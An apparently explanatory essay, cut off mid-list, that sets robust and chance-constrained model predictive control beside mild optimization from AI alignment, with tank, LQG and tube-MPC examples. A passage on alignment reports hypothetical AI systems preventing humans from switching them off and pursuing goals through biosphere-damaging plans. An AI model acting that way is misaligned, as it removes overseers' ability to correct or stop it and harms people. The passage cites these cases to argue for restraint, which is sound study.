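# Robust and Chance-Constrained Model Predictive Control as a Precedent for Bounded Optimization

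## What is model predictive control, and why compare it with mild optimization?

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a system using a mathematical model of it. At regular intervals, a computer uses the model to predict how the system would respond to different sequences of actions over a limited period. It picks the sequence with the best predicted result, carries out only the first action, measures what happened, and plans again. The method began in industry. Shell Oil engineers first applied a version of it in 1973, and Jacques Richalet and colleagues published the first description of applications in 1976, as Qin and Badgwell recount in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (2003). By the end of 1999, MPC had more than 4,500 applications worldwide, most of them in oil refineries and petrochemical plants. It has since become common in robotics.

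Plain MPC plans as if its model were exact, though no model is. Two extensions give up some performance to keep the system within its limits when the model is wrong. Robust MPC does this for every error up to a stated size, while chance-constrained MPC allows a small, stated probability of breaching a limit.

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed something that sounds similar. They suggest that a capable AI system should pursue its goal without pushing as hard as it can, an approach called mild optimization. Whether the engineering method is a precedent for mild optimization depends on what each gives up and which error each guards against.

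### One cycle of MPC

The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the system at a given moment, such as the position and speed of a cart. The *input* is whatever the controller can set, such as the cart's acceleration. The *model* is a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input. The *cost* is a number that scores a predicted course of events, where lower is better. *Constraints* are limits the plan must satisfy, either on the state (the cart must stay clear of the wall) or on the input (the motor has a maximum force). The *horizon* is the number of steps the plan covers.

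Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, divides the cycle into four steps:

1. Estimate the current state from the latest measurements.
2. Solve the planning problem from that state, over the whole horizon.
3. Apply the first input of the resulting plan.
4. Measure again, move the horizon forward by one step, and repeat.

Write x(k) for the predicted state k steps ahead, u(k) for the planned input at that step, and N for the horizon. The problem in step 2 is then to choose the inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimize

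ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N))

subject to

- x(0) = the measured state
- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) at every step
- x(k) and u(k) within their limits at every step
- x(N) inside a terminal set, in designs that use one.

Here f is the model and ℓ is the cost of a single step. The terminal cost V represents the costs incurred after the horizon ends. The terminal set also accounts for what happens after the horizon, by requiring the plan to end in a state from which a known, simple controller could continue safely.

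An example from the standard textbook, Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), *Model Predictive Control*, illustrates the cycle. The next state is x + u, the input must lie between −1 and 1, and the horizon is two steps. The objective penalizes the squares of the state and the input, so the controller aims to bring the state to zero with small inputs. From x = 10, the best plan is to apply −1 twice, which takes the state to 9 and then to 8. The controller applies the first −1, discards the second, measures the new state of 9 and solves the problem again. Once the state is within 5/3 of zero, the best first move covers three fifths of the remaining distance. Each plan is a fixed list of inputs, but because the controller recomputes it from each new measurement, the inputs it applies respond to what has actually happened. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this as embedding feedback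 into open-loop optimization, where "open-loop" means planning without regard to later measurements.

### A tank with a rim at 10 metres

The dynamics of that textbook case also describe a water tank. Let x be the level in metres and u the change in level that the pumps and valves produce in one step. Then

next level = level + u + w

where w is the *disturbance*, the part of the outcome that the model does not predict: rain, a sticking valve, somebody upstream opening a sluice. The *nominal model* is the same equation with w set to zero. The tank overflows at 10 m, and a computed level above 10 stands for water going over the rim. Stored water has value, so higher levels are worth more. To keep the arithmetic simple there is no limit on u.

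Two descriptions of the disturbance w are useful. The first assumes only that w always lies within 0.2 m of zero. The second assumes that w follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, independently at each step. The two do not quite agree, because a Gaussian disturbance falls more than 0.2 m from zero about once in 22 steps. The tank also has a correction rule with a feedback gain of 0.5, so if the level is 0.2 m above plan, the rule lowers the next input by 0.1 m. Plain MPC does not need this rule, but robust MPC uses it to keep the real level inside a *tube*, a band around the planned level.

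Suppose the level is 9.4 m and the horizon is three steps. The controller chooses u(0), u(1) and u(2) to maximize x(1) + x(2) + x(3), with none of the three levels above 10. The sum therefore cannot exceed 30, and only the plan u = (0.6, 0, 0) reaches 30. So the best plan under the nominal model raises the water to the rim in one step and holds it there.

With the disturbance included, the controller applies u = 0.6 and the level becomes 10 + w. If w is −0.1, the level is 9.9, and the next plan adds 0.1 to return to the rim. If w is at all positive, the tank overflows. With Gaussian disturbances that happens at half of all steps, so the chance of ten steps without an overflow is 1 in 1,024. Brüdigam (2021), in *(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control*, gives the same 50% chance that any state exactly on its limit will violate it at the next step under zero-mean Gaussian noise.

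Even with an ordinary objective, an optimizer ends up on a constraint boundary whenever the constraint rules out a solution that scores better. In Brüdigam's example, a linearized model of a power converter, the objective is only to bring two state variables back to zero. From the chosen starting point, the unconstrained optimal trajectory first takes one of them above its limit of 2.8. With the limit imposed, the variable rises to 2.8 and then moves along the constraint.

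Qin and Badgwell note that in the process industries, the most economic operating point of a plant unit often lies where several constraints meet. Richalet and colleagues had already argued that steadier control earns little by itself, and that the gain comes from moving the target closer to a limit without crossing it. On one refinery column, they reported benefits of $150,000 a year from a higher flow of the lighter product. Keeping a margin between the planned state and a limit gives up some of that gain.

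Replanning does not remove the problem, because the measurement arrives after the water has gone over. Lee states the general point as "Predicted feasibility is not physical safety", and adds that model errors matter most when the plan runs close to a constraint. In one of Lee's examples, a cart moving towards a wall at 1 m/s can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 m to stop. If a late or faulty measurement shows that only 0.15 m of the required clearance is left, no new plan can preserve that clearance, however quickly it is computed.

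Raković (2016), in lecture slides on *Robust Model Predictive Control*, uses the tank's equation to show how disturbances, which plain MPC leaves out, affect planning. If the equation has no disturbance term w, the starting level and the planned inputs determine every future level. Once w is included, future levels also depend on disturbances that have not happened yet, so a sensible later input has to depend on the level at that time. Raković advises designing for robustness from the start, because an optimal controller is not automatically robust.

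### Three things that can be wrong

The overflow was caused by a *prediction error*, because the next level differed from the one the model predicted. Everything else in the problem was right, including the rim height of 10 m and the assumption that more water was better. A perfect forecast of w would have prevented the overflow.

A *constraint error* is a mistake in the limits themselves. Suppose the tank has settled on one side and now spills at 9.7 m, or an old seam has an unrecorded weakness and gives way under the pressure of 9 m of water. The controller can then predict every level to the millimetre, stay within the 10 m limit at every step, and still flood the yard.

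With an *objective error*, the cost function does not match what people want. The rule "higher levels are worth more" may have been a fair summary of the operator's wishes when it was written. But a controller that fully optimizes for it never releases water, so the fields below the tank go dry, even though the forecasts are correct and nothing overflows. Better prediction would not fix this, because it would only help the controller keep the tank full more reliably.

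The line between the last two errors depends partly on how the designer writes the problem. The operator could add a minimum daily release as a constraint and leave the objective unchanged. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), which deals with frontier AI systems, recommends this approach in general. Some aims should be constraints that no amount of other benefit can outweigh, and the system should optimize its softer preferences only among the options that remain. This works for aims that somebody has thought of. For the rest, the paper points to Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy measure tends to become unreliable once a system optimizes it directly.

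### Mild optimization

Objective error is the main worry behind mild optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, illustrates mild optimization with the example of asking a very capable AI system to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops. It does not go on to cover the galaxies with pink cars or try to improve its score in the twentieth decimal place.

Yudkowsky argues that giving the system a modest goal does not limit how much it does. Suppose the goal is worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that further pink cars add nothing. The system can never be entirely certain that it has succeeded, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car still ranks above one with a 0.999 chance. A maximizer therefore always has a reason to do more, such as repainting the car, guarding it, or building a spare.

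*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, describes a less exotic version. A robot that walks over and makes a sandwich might succeed 99.9% of the time. Part of the remaining risk is that a person steps in and switches it off. A policy that prevents such interventions might raise the figure to 99.9999%, so a system that ranks policies by probability of success would rank it higher. A mild optimizer would accept the 99.9% policy and stop looking for a better one.

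The 2016 research agenda behind that talk, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, asks for systems that pursue their goals "without trying too hard". Such a system stops once it has achieved the goal pretty well, instead of using more resources to search for the best possible score. The agenda distinguishes value specification, which tries to write better objectives, from error tolerance, which tries to avoid bad outcomes even when the objective is somewhat off. In its example, a system looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The researchers might approve of a plan to rent computers and search widely through possible remedies, but disapprove of a plan to multiply robotic laboratories that work fast and damage the biosphere. Both plans serve the stated goal, and a more capable system is better at finding plans of the second sort, just as a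 better game-playing program is more likely to find a glitch that inflates its score. Strong optimization can expose any flaw in the rest of the design, while a system that searches less hard may never find it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a broader case for restraint. It argues that nobody can translate a developer's intentions perfectly into a formal objective or know in advance when further optimization will become harmful, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. This is a conclusion about policy, and it does not settle what form a limit inside the system should take.

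The oldest candidate is *satisficing*, which means accepting any option that reaches a set level of performance. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in 1956. His concern, unlike Yudkowsky's, was that searching for an optimum may waste time, energy and resources, as *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions* (2026) summarizes it. That argument holds even when the objective is perfect. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the alignment concern. It proposes that AI systems meet several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without driving any single objective to an extreme.

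Satisficing permits mild plans but does not require them. If the rule accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car, it also accepts a plan with a 99.999999% chance, whatever steps that plan takes. Later proposals try to fix this, such as the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the higher-scoring actions in a trusted set.

### Where the two ideas meet

An engineer who has watched the tank overflow will set the controller to plan for a level somewhat below 10 m. The tank then holds less water than the nominal model allows, but the engineer accepts the loss because the model isn't accurate to the centimetre. Someone who builds a mild optimizer also accepts a lower score than the system could reach, because the score is unreliable at the extremes. In both cases the designer deliberately passes up the best solution to the formal problem because that problem doesn't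 match the world exactly.

The engineer doubts the prediction and takes the rim and the value of water as given, whereas the alignment researcher mostly doubts the objective. So one question is whether a controller that keeps a margin is a mild optimizer, or whether it still optimizes just as hard within tighter constraints.

The other question is which guarantees still hold for an AI system that learns its model from data or acts in the world at large, and under what assumptions. The proofs behind robust and chance-constrained MPC assume a known list of states, known limits and a description of the disturbance. An engineer can supply all three for a tank, but such an AI system may have none of them in reliable form.

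## Why can an optimal controller fail when its model is slightly wrong?

The tank overflowed because the best plan under the nominal model lay exactly on a limit. Optimal controllers can also fail in problems without limits. The controller bases each action on the latest measurement. If the system responds somewhat more strongly or later than the model predicts, each correction can increase the deviation it was meant to reduce, and the state moves further and further from its target. Engineers call such a loop unstable and use two numbers to describe how far a design is from instability.

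### Gain margin and phase margin

The tank's correction rule has a feedback gain of 0.5. If the pumps and valves actually move m times as much water as the model assumes, a deviation e from the planned level becomes (1 − 0.5m)e one step later. With m = 1, the deviation halves at each step. With m = 3, the correction overshoots and the deviation changes sign, but it still halves in size at each step and dies out. At m = 4, the level swings up and down forever, and above 4 the swings grow. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the real response can differ from the modelled one before the loop becomes unstable, which is 4 in this case.

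The *phase margin* applies the same idea to delay. Deviations in the tank still die out if the rule uses readings that are two steps old, but they grow if the readings are three steps old. Engineers express this margin in degrees of a cycle because a given delay does more harm to a fast oscillation than to a slow one. The tank's critical oscillation takes about 12.4 steps, and a delay of about 2.6 steps is enough to sustain it, so the phase margin is roughly 76 degrees.

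### The regulator's guarantee

The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), the standard optimal controller of the 1960s, is MPC with a linear model, a quadratic cost, no constraints and an infinite horizon. Its control rule multiplies each measured state variable by a constant gain.

According to MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a set of lecture notes, a loop controlled by the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) stays stable if the real response is anywhere from half to twice the modelled one (a gain margin of 6 decibels), or if it lags by up to 60 degrees. The gain margin in fact has no upper limit. These margins require only that the cost penalize every state variable and every input, with no terms that mix the two. The cost function doesn't account for modelling errors, so this robustness is a by-product of optimality.

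The guarantee assumes a controller that acts continuously. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-state example in discrete time, where the controller acts in steps, as MPC does. If r is the penalty on the input, the loop becomes unstable when the input is stronger than modelled by a fraction 2√r. With r = 0.0001, an error of 2% is enough, even though the controller measures both states exactly.

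Engineers sought these margins because early designs had performed badly. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe a field in crisis by 1975, after engineers had tried optimal designs on realistic problems. They recount a classified study that simulated a Trident submarine in moderately rough seas, where an optimal controller made it surface unexpectedly. They also cite a disappointing study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft, which recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" for modifying designs based on pure theory. Safonov and Fan conclude that the designers had paid too little attention to margins.

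Michael Athans of MIT, who worked on both studies, gave a different account of the submarine in *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124* (Athans, 1984). He recalled that large disturbances pushed one of the control surfaces to its stop, and the submarine oscillated for as long as the surface stayed there. A surface at its stop doesn't respond to further commands, so the control loop is weaker than the model assumes. Athans realized that nobody knew how much weakening such a design could tolerate when it had several inputs. His students soon found the answer for the regulator. P. K. Wong proved the gain margins in 1975, and Michael Safonov added the 60-degree phase margin.

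The F-8C is weaker evidence about margins than the submarine because any of several other limitations could have hurt its performance. *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft*, by Athans, Greene and colleagues, describes a design with a separate optimal controller for each of up to 16 flight conditions. The rules of the study excluded sensors for airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, and the computer took only eight measurements a second. The system also had to infer from its remaining sensors which flight condition it was in.

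### Doyle's counterexample

Aircraft and submarines have states that no sensor measures directly, and so do much simpler machines. In MIT's teaching laboratory, sensors measure two of a magnetic levitation rig's three state variables and only one of a propeller arm's. Engineers usually estimate the unmeasured states with a *Kalman filter*, which runs a copy of the model alongside the real system and uses the measurements to keep correcting it. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, it is the best possible estimator. Feeding its estimates to the regulator gives the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller, which is optimal for a system with noisy, partial measurements.

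One might expect an optimal estimator to leave the regulator's margins roughly intact. In 1978 John Doyle, then a consultant at Honeywell, showed that it can destroy them. Doyle's system has two states:

- rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
- rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + mu + w
- measurement = x₁ + v

Here w is the disturbance, v is sensor noise of intensity 1, and m is the real strength of the input, which the model takes to be exactly 1. Without control, both states grow. The cost per unit of time is p(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger p means that the designer cares more about deviations and less about effort. Let s be the intensity of the disturbance. The optimal controller then has two parts:

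- The regulator applies u = −a × (estimated x₁ + estimated x₂), where a = 2 + √(4 + p).
- The filter corrects both estimates at a rate of b × (measurement − estimated x₁), where b = 2 + √(4 + s).

If sensors measure both states, the controller needs no filter, and the loop is stable whenever m is greater than 2/a. Since a is always above 4, the loop stays stable even if the input loses half its strength or is amplified by any factor, which matches the regulator's guarantee.

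With the filter back in the loop, the real system and the filter's copy of the model receive the same input when m = 1. The input cancels out of the estimation error, which dies away whatever the regulator does, so the filter and regulator can be designed separately. When m differs from 1, the real system receives mu and the copy receives u. The difference, (m − 1)u, enters the estimation error, the error changes the next estimate, and the estimate changes u. This creates a second feedback loop that neither the filter design nor the regulator design accounts for.

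For the whole system to be stable, two quantities must both be positive:

- 1 + (1 − m)ab
- a + b − 4 + 2(m − 1)ab

The first requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(ab). The product ab grows with p and s, so the tolerance shrinks:

| p and s | a × b | Excess input strength that destabilizes the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9 | 5.6% |
| 96 | 144 | 0.7% |
| 9,996 | 10,404 | 0.01% |

The second condition sets a lower limit that tightens in the same way. Large enough values of p and s make the tolerance arbitrarily small in both directions, so no margin holds for all LQG controllers. Doyle pointed out that designers had often raised these two numbers because they believed it made a controller less sensitive to errors. He also noted that stable systems can show the same behaviour, so the system's initial instability isn't essential.

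As a repair, Doyle also suggested making the filter deliberately worse than optimal by designing it for noise that does not exist. This idea grew into loop transfer recovery, a method that tries to restore the regulator's margins. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) still presents the method to practitioners, using torque control of a DC motor as the worked example.

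### Is the fragility rare in practice?

Doyle proved that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins, but not that most of them are fragile. Ursu and Toader, defending the method, argue that his counterexample cannot compromise the whole theory. The control engineer Sigurd Skogestad has asked Doyle whether the problem matters in practice. Much of modern MPC amounts to LQG with constraints, yet its users seldom mention margins. Perhaps engineers who choose sensible weights rarely encounter the problem.

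In Skogestad's calculations for Doyle's system, no choice of weights gives an adequate margin. Because a and b are never below 4, the loop never tolerates an input more than 6.25% too strong, which Skogestad considers unacceptable in practice. The margins return if the filter is instead designed on the assumption that w is enormous and acts only on x₂, where the input acts. At an assumed intensity of 1, the loop tolerates an input 8% too strong. At a million it tolerates anything from about half to six times the modelled strength, and at a trillion it nearly matches the regulator. But at such intensities the assumed noise is a tuning parameter and no longer describes any real disturbance. A conventional controller, tuned by a simple rule with no optimal estimator, tolerated any input from a third of its modelled strength upward.

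An earlier exchange on Skogestad's website, *You are not fair with LQG!*, shows how easy it is to misjudge a controller's robustness. A reader objected that a textbook example had made LQG look bad, and supplied a retuned design that responded well. The first reply conceded the point, but the concession was withdrawn in 2005 because the reader had improved only the response to a new target. The feedback part was identical to the textbook's, and its robustness was still poor.

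Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate course on feedback and learning, accepts optimal control in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026) as a "local framework" that helps an engineer tune many gains at once, but rejects it as a universal recipe for decisions under uncertainty. Recht argues that with long horizons and uncertain measurements, the problem can't be solved exactly, so nobody can be sure what an approximate optimizer is optimizing. Recht also calls the regulator's robustness margins a mathematical illusion, since they can vanish when an estimator is added to the loop. Robustness then has to come from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

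Skogestad's numbers show that an LQG controller can have excellent margins, which counts against the strongest reading of this. But they support Recht's more relevant point, that the optimal cost doesn't show whether a design is fragile. Somebody therefore has to know which error to test for. That is manageable with two states and one input, but much harder when the model is a large simulator, the subject of a later lecture in the same course, *Reticulating Splines* (2026). Two systems can behave almost identically on their own and completely differently under feedback, so a model must be "perfect in exactly the right places", and the modeller usually can't tell in advance which places. Extra detail elsewhere may not help. Recht mentions an autonomous driving study in which a crude model with a low sampling rate did as well as a more accurate one.

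### How much data would fix the model?

If fragility comes from a wrong coefficient, the obvious answer is to measure the coefficient better. Lee and colleagues worked out how much data that takes. In their setting, an algorithm receives N recorded runs of an unknown linear system and must return a fixed linear controller. They proved a lower bound on its *excess cost*, the amount by which it costs more to run than the best controller for the true system. Once N is large enough, the excess cost for the worst system in a small neighbourhood is at least

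(1/4) × (sensitivity ÷ information) ÷ N

The formula is for a single unknown parameter. Sensitivity measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer gets the parameter wrong, and information measures how much the designer learns about it from one run.

In a discrete-time version of Doyle's example, let r be both the input penalty and the variance of the sensor noise. As r shrinks, the cost of the best controller approaches a constant, but the sensitivity grows as 2,048 ÷ r^1.5. If r falls by a factor of 100, it takes about 1,000 times as many runs to reach the same excess cost. A better sensor makes learning harder because the optimal controller relies more aggressively on the model.

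A better algorithm cannot remove this problem, because the plain method of fitting the most likely model and then optimizing as if it were exact already improves at the best possible rate as data accumulates. Lee and colleagues look instead to better-chosen experiments, different sensors or a different objective. They call the example contrived, but they find the same growth rate in a variant that is stable without control, and similar sensitivity in real systems that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others.

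The bound also assumes that the true system is among the models the algorithm can choose from. If the modeller fixes one coefficient at a slightly wrong value and the algorithm learns only the others, the excess cost grows with the square of that error times the sensitivity, and more data doesn't reduce it.

### The optimizer's curse

Doyle's example depends on the details of one system. More generally, when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an unbiased random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, and with 1,000 options it averages 3.24. The search selects for favourable errors, and a wider search finds larger ones. A planner that searches a learned model for high-scoring plans has the same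 problem.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their example with three options, the expected disappointment (the chosen option's estimate minus its true value) is 0.85 if all three are equally good. It falls as the true values move apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. Their 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for options spaced one standard deviation apart.

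When the options are equally good, the curse causes only disappointment, because any other choice would have been as good. It leads to worse choices when some estimates are more reliable than others. If we add an eleventh option whose value is known to be exactly 0.5, at least one of the ten worthless options will have a higher estimate about 97% of the time, so picking the highest estimate nearly always means picking a worthless option.

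Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy shrinks each estimate towards its prior expectation, and shrinks it more if its error is larger. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a similar analysis in a paper published a year after theirs. If the true values of ten options vary with a standard deviation of 1, as the errors do, the right correction halves every estimate. The winner's estimate then drops from an average of 2.18 to 1.09, which is its average true value. Halving every estimate leaves their order unchanged, so the same option still wins. The correction changes the decision only where the errors differ in size, as with the eleventh option, and it requires knowing how large they are.

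## How do constraint tightening and tubes turn an error bound into a guarantee?

Smith and Winkler's correction requires the typical size of each error, whereas robust MPC requires a bound that the errors never exceed, which for the tank is 0.2 m per step. The designer uses this bound to calculate the farthest the real level can be from the planned level, then has the controller plan to stay at least that far below the rim.

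A more direct method, min-max MPC, would check each plan against every possible sequence of disturbances. For the tank, it only needs to check the extreme sequences, in which the disturbance is 0.2 m up or down at each step. There are 8 of these over three steps, but more than a billion over thirty. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robust MPC for tracking constrained unicycle robots with additive disturbances* that the computation required for min-max MPC grows exponentially with the horizon, while for a tube with a linear system it grows only linearly. With a tube, the controller makes a single plan under the nominal model and holds it to stricter limits than the real ones, which is called constraint tightening.

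### Separating the error from the plan

The method is simplest for a linear system:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w

Here x⁺ is the next state, and A and B are fixed matrices that describe how the current state and input affect it. The disturbance w can take any value in a known, bounded set W. For the tank, A and B are both 1, and W is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 m.

With z for the planned state and v for the planned input, the nominal model is

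z⁺ = Az + Bv

The error e is the difference between the real state and the planned one, x − z. Instead of applying the planned input as it stands, the controller adds a correction proportional to the error:

u = v + K(x − z)

The designer fixes K in advance. The tank's feedback gain of 0.5 corresponds to K = −0.5, since the rule lowers the input when the level is too high. Subtracting the nominal equation from the real one gives

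e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w

The planned state and planned input cancel, so the error behaves the same way whatever the controller plans. The designer can therefore calculate the worst-case error once, before the controller runs. This cancellation failed in Doyle's example because the model used the wrong value for the strength of the input. Here that value is correct, and W covers everything else.

### The 9.6 m set-point

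Suppose first that the tank has no correction rule. The error equation is then e⁺ = e + w, so each step can add another 0.2 m to the error. After 50 steps the real level could be 10 m away from the planned level, a gap equal to the tank's full depth.

With the correction rule, the equation becomes e⁺ = 0.5e + w. Half of the old error disappears at each step before the new disturbance arrives:

| Steps ahead | Largest error without correction | Largest error with gain 0.5 |
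|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 0.3 m |
| 3 | 0.6 m | 0.35 m |
| 4 | 0.8 m | 0.375 m |
| Many | grows without limit | approaches 0.4 m |

The last column is the sum 0.2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), which converges to 0.4 m. The highest safe set-point for the correction rule is therefore 9.6 m, which keeps the real level between 9.2 and 10 m as long as the disturbances stay within their bound. At a set-point of 9.7 m, three upward disturbances of 0.2 m in a row would take the level to 9.9, 10 and then 10.05 m, and the tank would overflow.

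The margin depends on the gain as well as the disturbance. For gains between 0 and 1, it is 0.2 m divided by the gain, so a gain of 0.1 needs a margin of 2 m. A gain of 1 removes the whole error at each step and needs only 0.2 m. No controller can work with a smaller margin, because the disturbance arrives after the controller has chosen the input. But a higher gain is more sensitive to errors in the model. With a gain of 1, the system stays stable only if the input's actual effect is less than twice what the model predicts, compared with four times for a gain of 0.5. A gain of 1 also keeps the level oscillating indefinitely if the level readings are one step old.

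The correction also uses part of the available input. With a gain of 0.5 and an error of 0.4 m, the correction changes the input by 0.2 m. If the pumps and valves could change the level by at most 1 m per step, the plan could use only 0.8 m of that.

### Invariant sets

If the error is in the band from −0.4 to 0.4 m, the correction shrinks it to at most 0.2 m and the disturbance adds at most 0.2 m, so the next error is also in the band. A set S with this property is called *robust positively invariant*, which means that (A + BK)e + w lies in S for every e in S and every w in W.

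With several state variables, S is a region of the state space instead of a band. The smallest possible one is the set of all errors that disturbances can build up over an unlimited time:

S = W + (A + BK)W + (A + BK)²W + …

Adding two sets here means collecting every sum of a member of one and a member of the other. The sum stays bounded if the correction makes errors decay to zero when there are no new disturbances.

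*Polyhedral Control Design* (2024), a survey of these set calculations, describes the usual shortcut for avoiding an infinite sum of sets. The designer adds the first N terms and finds a fraction α below 1 such that the next term, (A + BK)ᴺW, fits inside W scaled by α. Dividing the partial sum by 1 − α then gives an invariant set. For the tank this is exact even with N = 1, since 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. In higher dimensions the result is slightly too large. The designer can make the excess as small as desired, but a close approximation usually takes many terms and a lot of computation.

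The tightened limits follow from S. If X is the set of allowed states, the plan may use only those states z for which z + e lies in X for every e in S. If U is the set of allowed inputs, the plan may use only those inputs v for which v + Ke lies in U for every e in S. A plan that meets these conditions keeps the real system's state in X and its input in U.

The tube can take up a large part of the available room. *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) gives an example with two state variables, each with a target of zero. One must not exceed 1.85 and the other must not exceed 2, the input must stay within 2.4 of zero, and disturbances can shift each variable by up to 0.5 per step. Raković and Mayne optimized the correction rule to keep the tube small, and the resulting rule completely removes the effect of any one disturbance within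 four steps. Even so, the tube extends to 0.925 in one variable and 1 in the other, half the distance from the target to each limit, and the corrections take up about 37% of the input range.

### Why a plan always exists at the next step

So far, the guarantee holds only while the controller has a plan that respects the tightened limits. If the planning problem has no solution at some later step, the solver returns no control input.

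That can happen even without disturbances. For example, suppose a cart moves 5 m per step and can cut that distance by at most 1 m each step. At full braking, it covers 4, 3, 2 and 1 m before it stops, or 10 m in all. If a wall is 9 m ahead and the horizon is two steps, the controller finds an acceptable plan, because the cart covers only 7 m in that time. Two steps later, the cart is 2 m from the wall and needs 3 m to stop, so every plan ends in a collision.

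The terminal set, where every plan must end, excludes such plans. For a simple controller to continue safely from there forever, three conditions must hold for every state in the set:

- The state satisfies the tightened state limits.
- The input that the simple controller chooses there satisfies the tightened input limits.
- The next nominal state is also in the terminal set.

For the tank, the terminal set can be all levels up to 9.6 m, with a simple controller that does not adjust the pumps or valves, so the nominal level stays constant. For the cart, the terminal set would contain only positions and speeds from which it can still stop before the wall.

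*Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) gives a compact statement of the full planning problem. At each step the controller chooses a starting point z(0) and inputs v(0), …, v(N−1) that minimize the cost, subject to

- x − z(0) lies in S, where x is the measured state
- z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bv(k) at every step
- z(k) and v(k) satisfy the tightened limits at every step
- z(N) lies in the terminal set.

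The controller then applies v(0) + K(x − z(0)), measures the state again and re-solves the problem. The plan does not have to start at the measured state. If the tank's level is 9.8 m, the plan can start at 9.6 m and treat the 0.2 m difference as error.

The proof of recursive feasibility takes the plan from one step and turns it into a plan for the next. Suppose that the controller has a plan that meets all the conditions, and that it applies the first input. Because S is invariant, the new measured state lies within S of z(1), whatever disturbance occurred. The controller can now build a new plan as follows:

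1. Start at z(1) and drop the input it has already used.
2. Keep the remaining inputs. They lead through z(2), …, z(N), which already satisfied the tightened limits.
3. Add one more input at the end, the one that the simple controller would choose at z(N). By the definition of the terminal set, this input is allowed and the plan again ends in the terminal set.

The new problem therefore has at least one solution. The same argument applies at the step after that, and so on forever.

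The solver will often find a better plan than this shifted one, but the limits hold either way, because the argument requires only a plan that meets the conditions, even if it isn't the best one. If the solver runs out of time, the controller can use the shifted plan and stay within the limits.

### What Mayne, Seron and Raković proved

The standard theorem for this design comes from Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*. It concerns controllers that steer the state to a target, here taken to be zero, with a cost that increases with distance from it. If the planning problem has a solution at the start, then for every sequence of disturbances in W:

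- The state and input respect their real limits at every step.
- The distance between the state and the set S shrinks at least geometrically, so after i steps it is at most c × γⁱ times the initial distance, for some fixed c and some γ below 1.

The state converges to a set S rather than a point, because new disturbances keep pushing it away from the target. Mayne, Seron and Raković describe S as the "origin" of the disturbed system. Inside S, the best plan starts at the target and stays there, so the optimal cost is zero and the controller only applies the correction rule.

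The theorem applies to the tank if we replace "higher levels are worth more" with a cost on the distance from 9.6 m. The level then approaches the band from 9.2 to 10 m and remains there. If the disturbances stopped, the correction rule would halve the remaining error at each step and bring the level to 9.6 m. Under the tank's original objective, the limits still hold because the shifted-plan argument works for any cost, but the convergence result depends on the cost and would need a separate proof.

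Raković and Mayne restate the theorem for their own version of the controller and note that this protection adds little computation. The controller still solves a quadratic program, as plain linear MPC normally does, and the difficult set calculations happen in advance.

The proof only covers a controller that repeatedly solves the same problem, which is a practical gap because a new target changes the problem. In an example from *Robust tube-based MPC for tracking of constrained linear systems with additive disturbances* (Limon, Alvarado and colleagues, 2010), a two-step horizon is enough for one target, but after a switch to another target the controller needs at least six steps to find a feasible plan. The old terminal set, moved to the new target, may also no longer be invariant within the constraints.

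Limon and colleagues solve this by letting the controller choose a temporary target as part of the plan and penalizing that target's distance from the real one. The optimization problem then still has a solution however the operator changes the real target. If the requested level is out of reach, the system settles near the closest level that the tightened limits allow. They tested the controller on a laboratory plant of four connected tanks at the University of Seville, where it remained stable and reached its targets without a lasting offset.

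### Tubes that change size

A fixed tube, also called a rigid tube, has the same size at every step of the plan. In the tank, it reserves 0.4 m from the start, although the error cannot exceed 0.2 m one step after a measurement. The obvious improvement is to let the margin grow along the plan with the errors in the table above, which gives limits of 9.8, 9.7 and 9.65 m for the next three planned levels.

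The proof needs a small change. Suppose the plan starts at the measured level of 9.4 m and goes to 9.8, 9.7 and 9.65 m. The worst disturbance arrives, and the level reaches 10 m instead of 9.8. The new plan must start at 10 m, so the controller cannot reuse the old levels unchanged. It can, however, add what remains of the 0.2 m deviation after each correction:

- One step ahead, 9.7 + 0.1 = 9.8 m.
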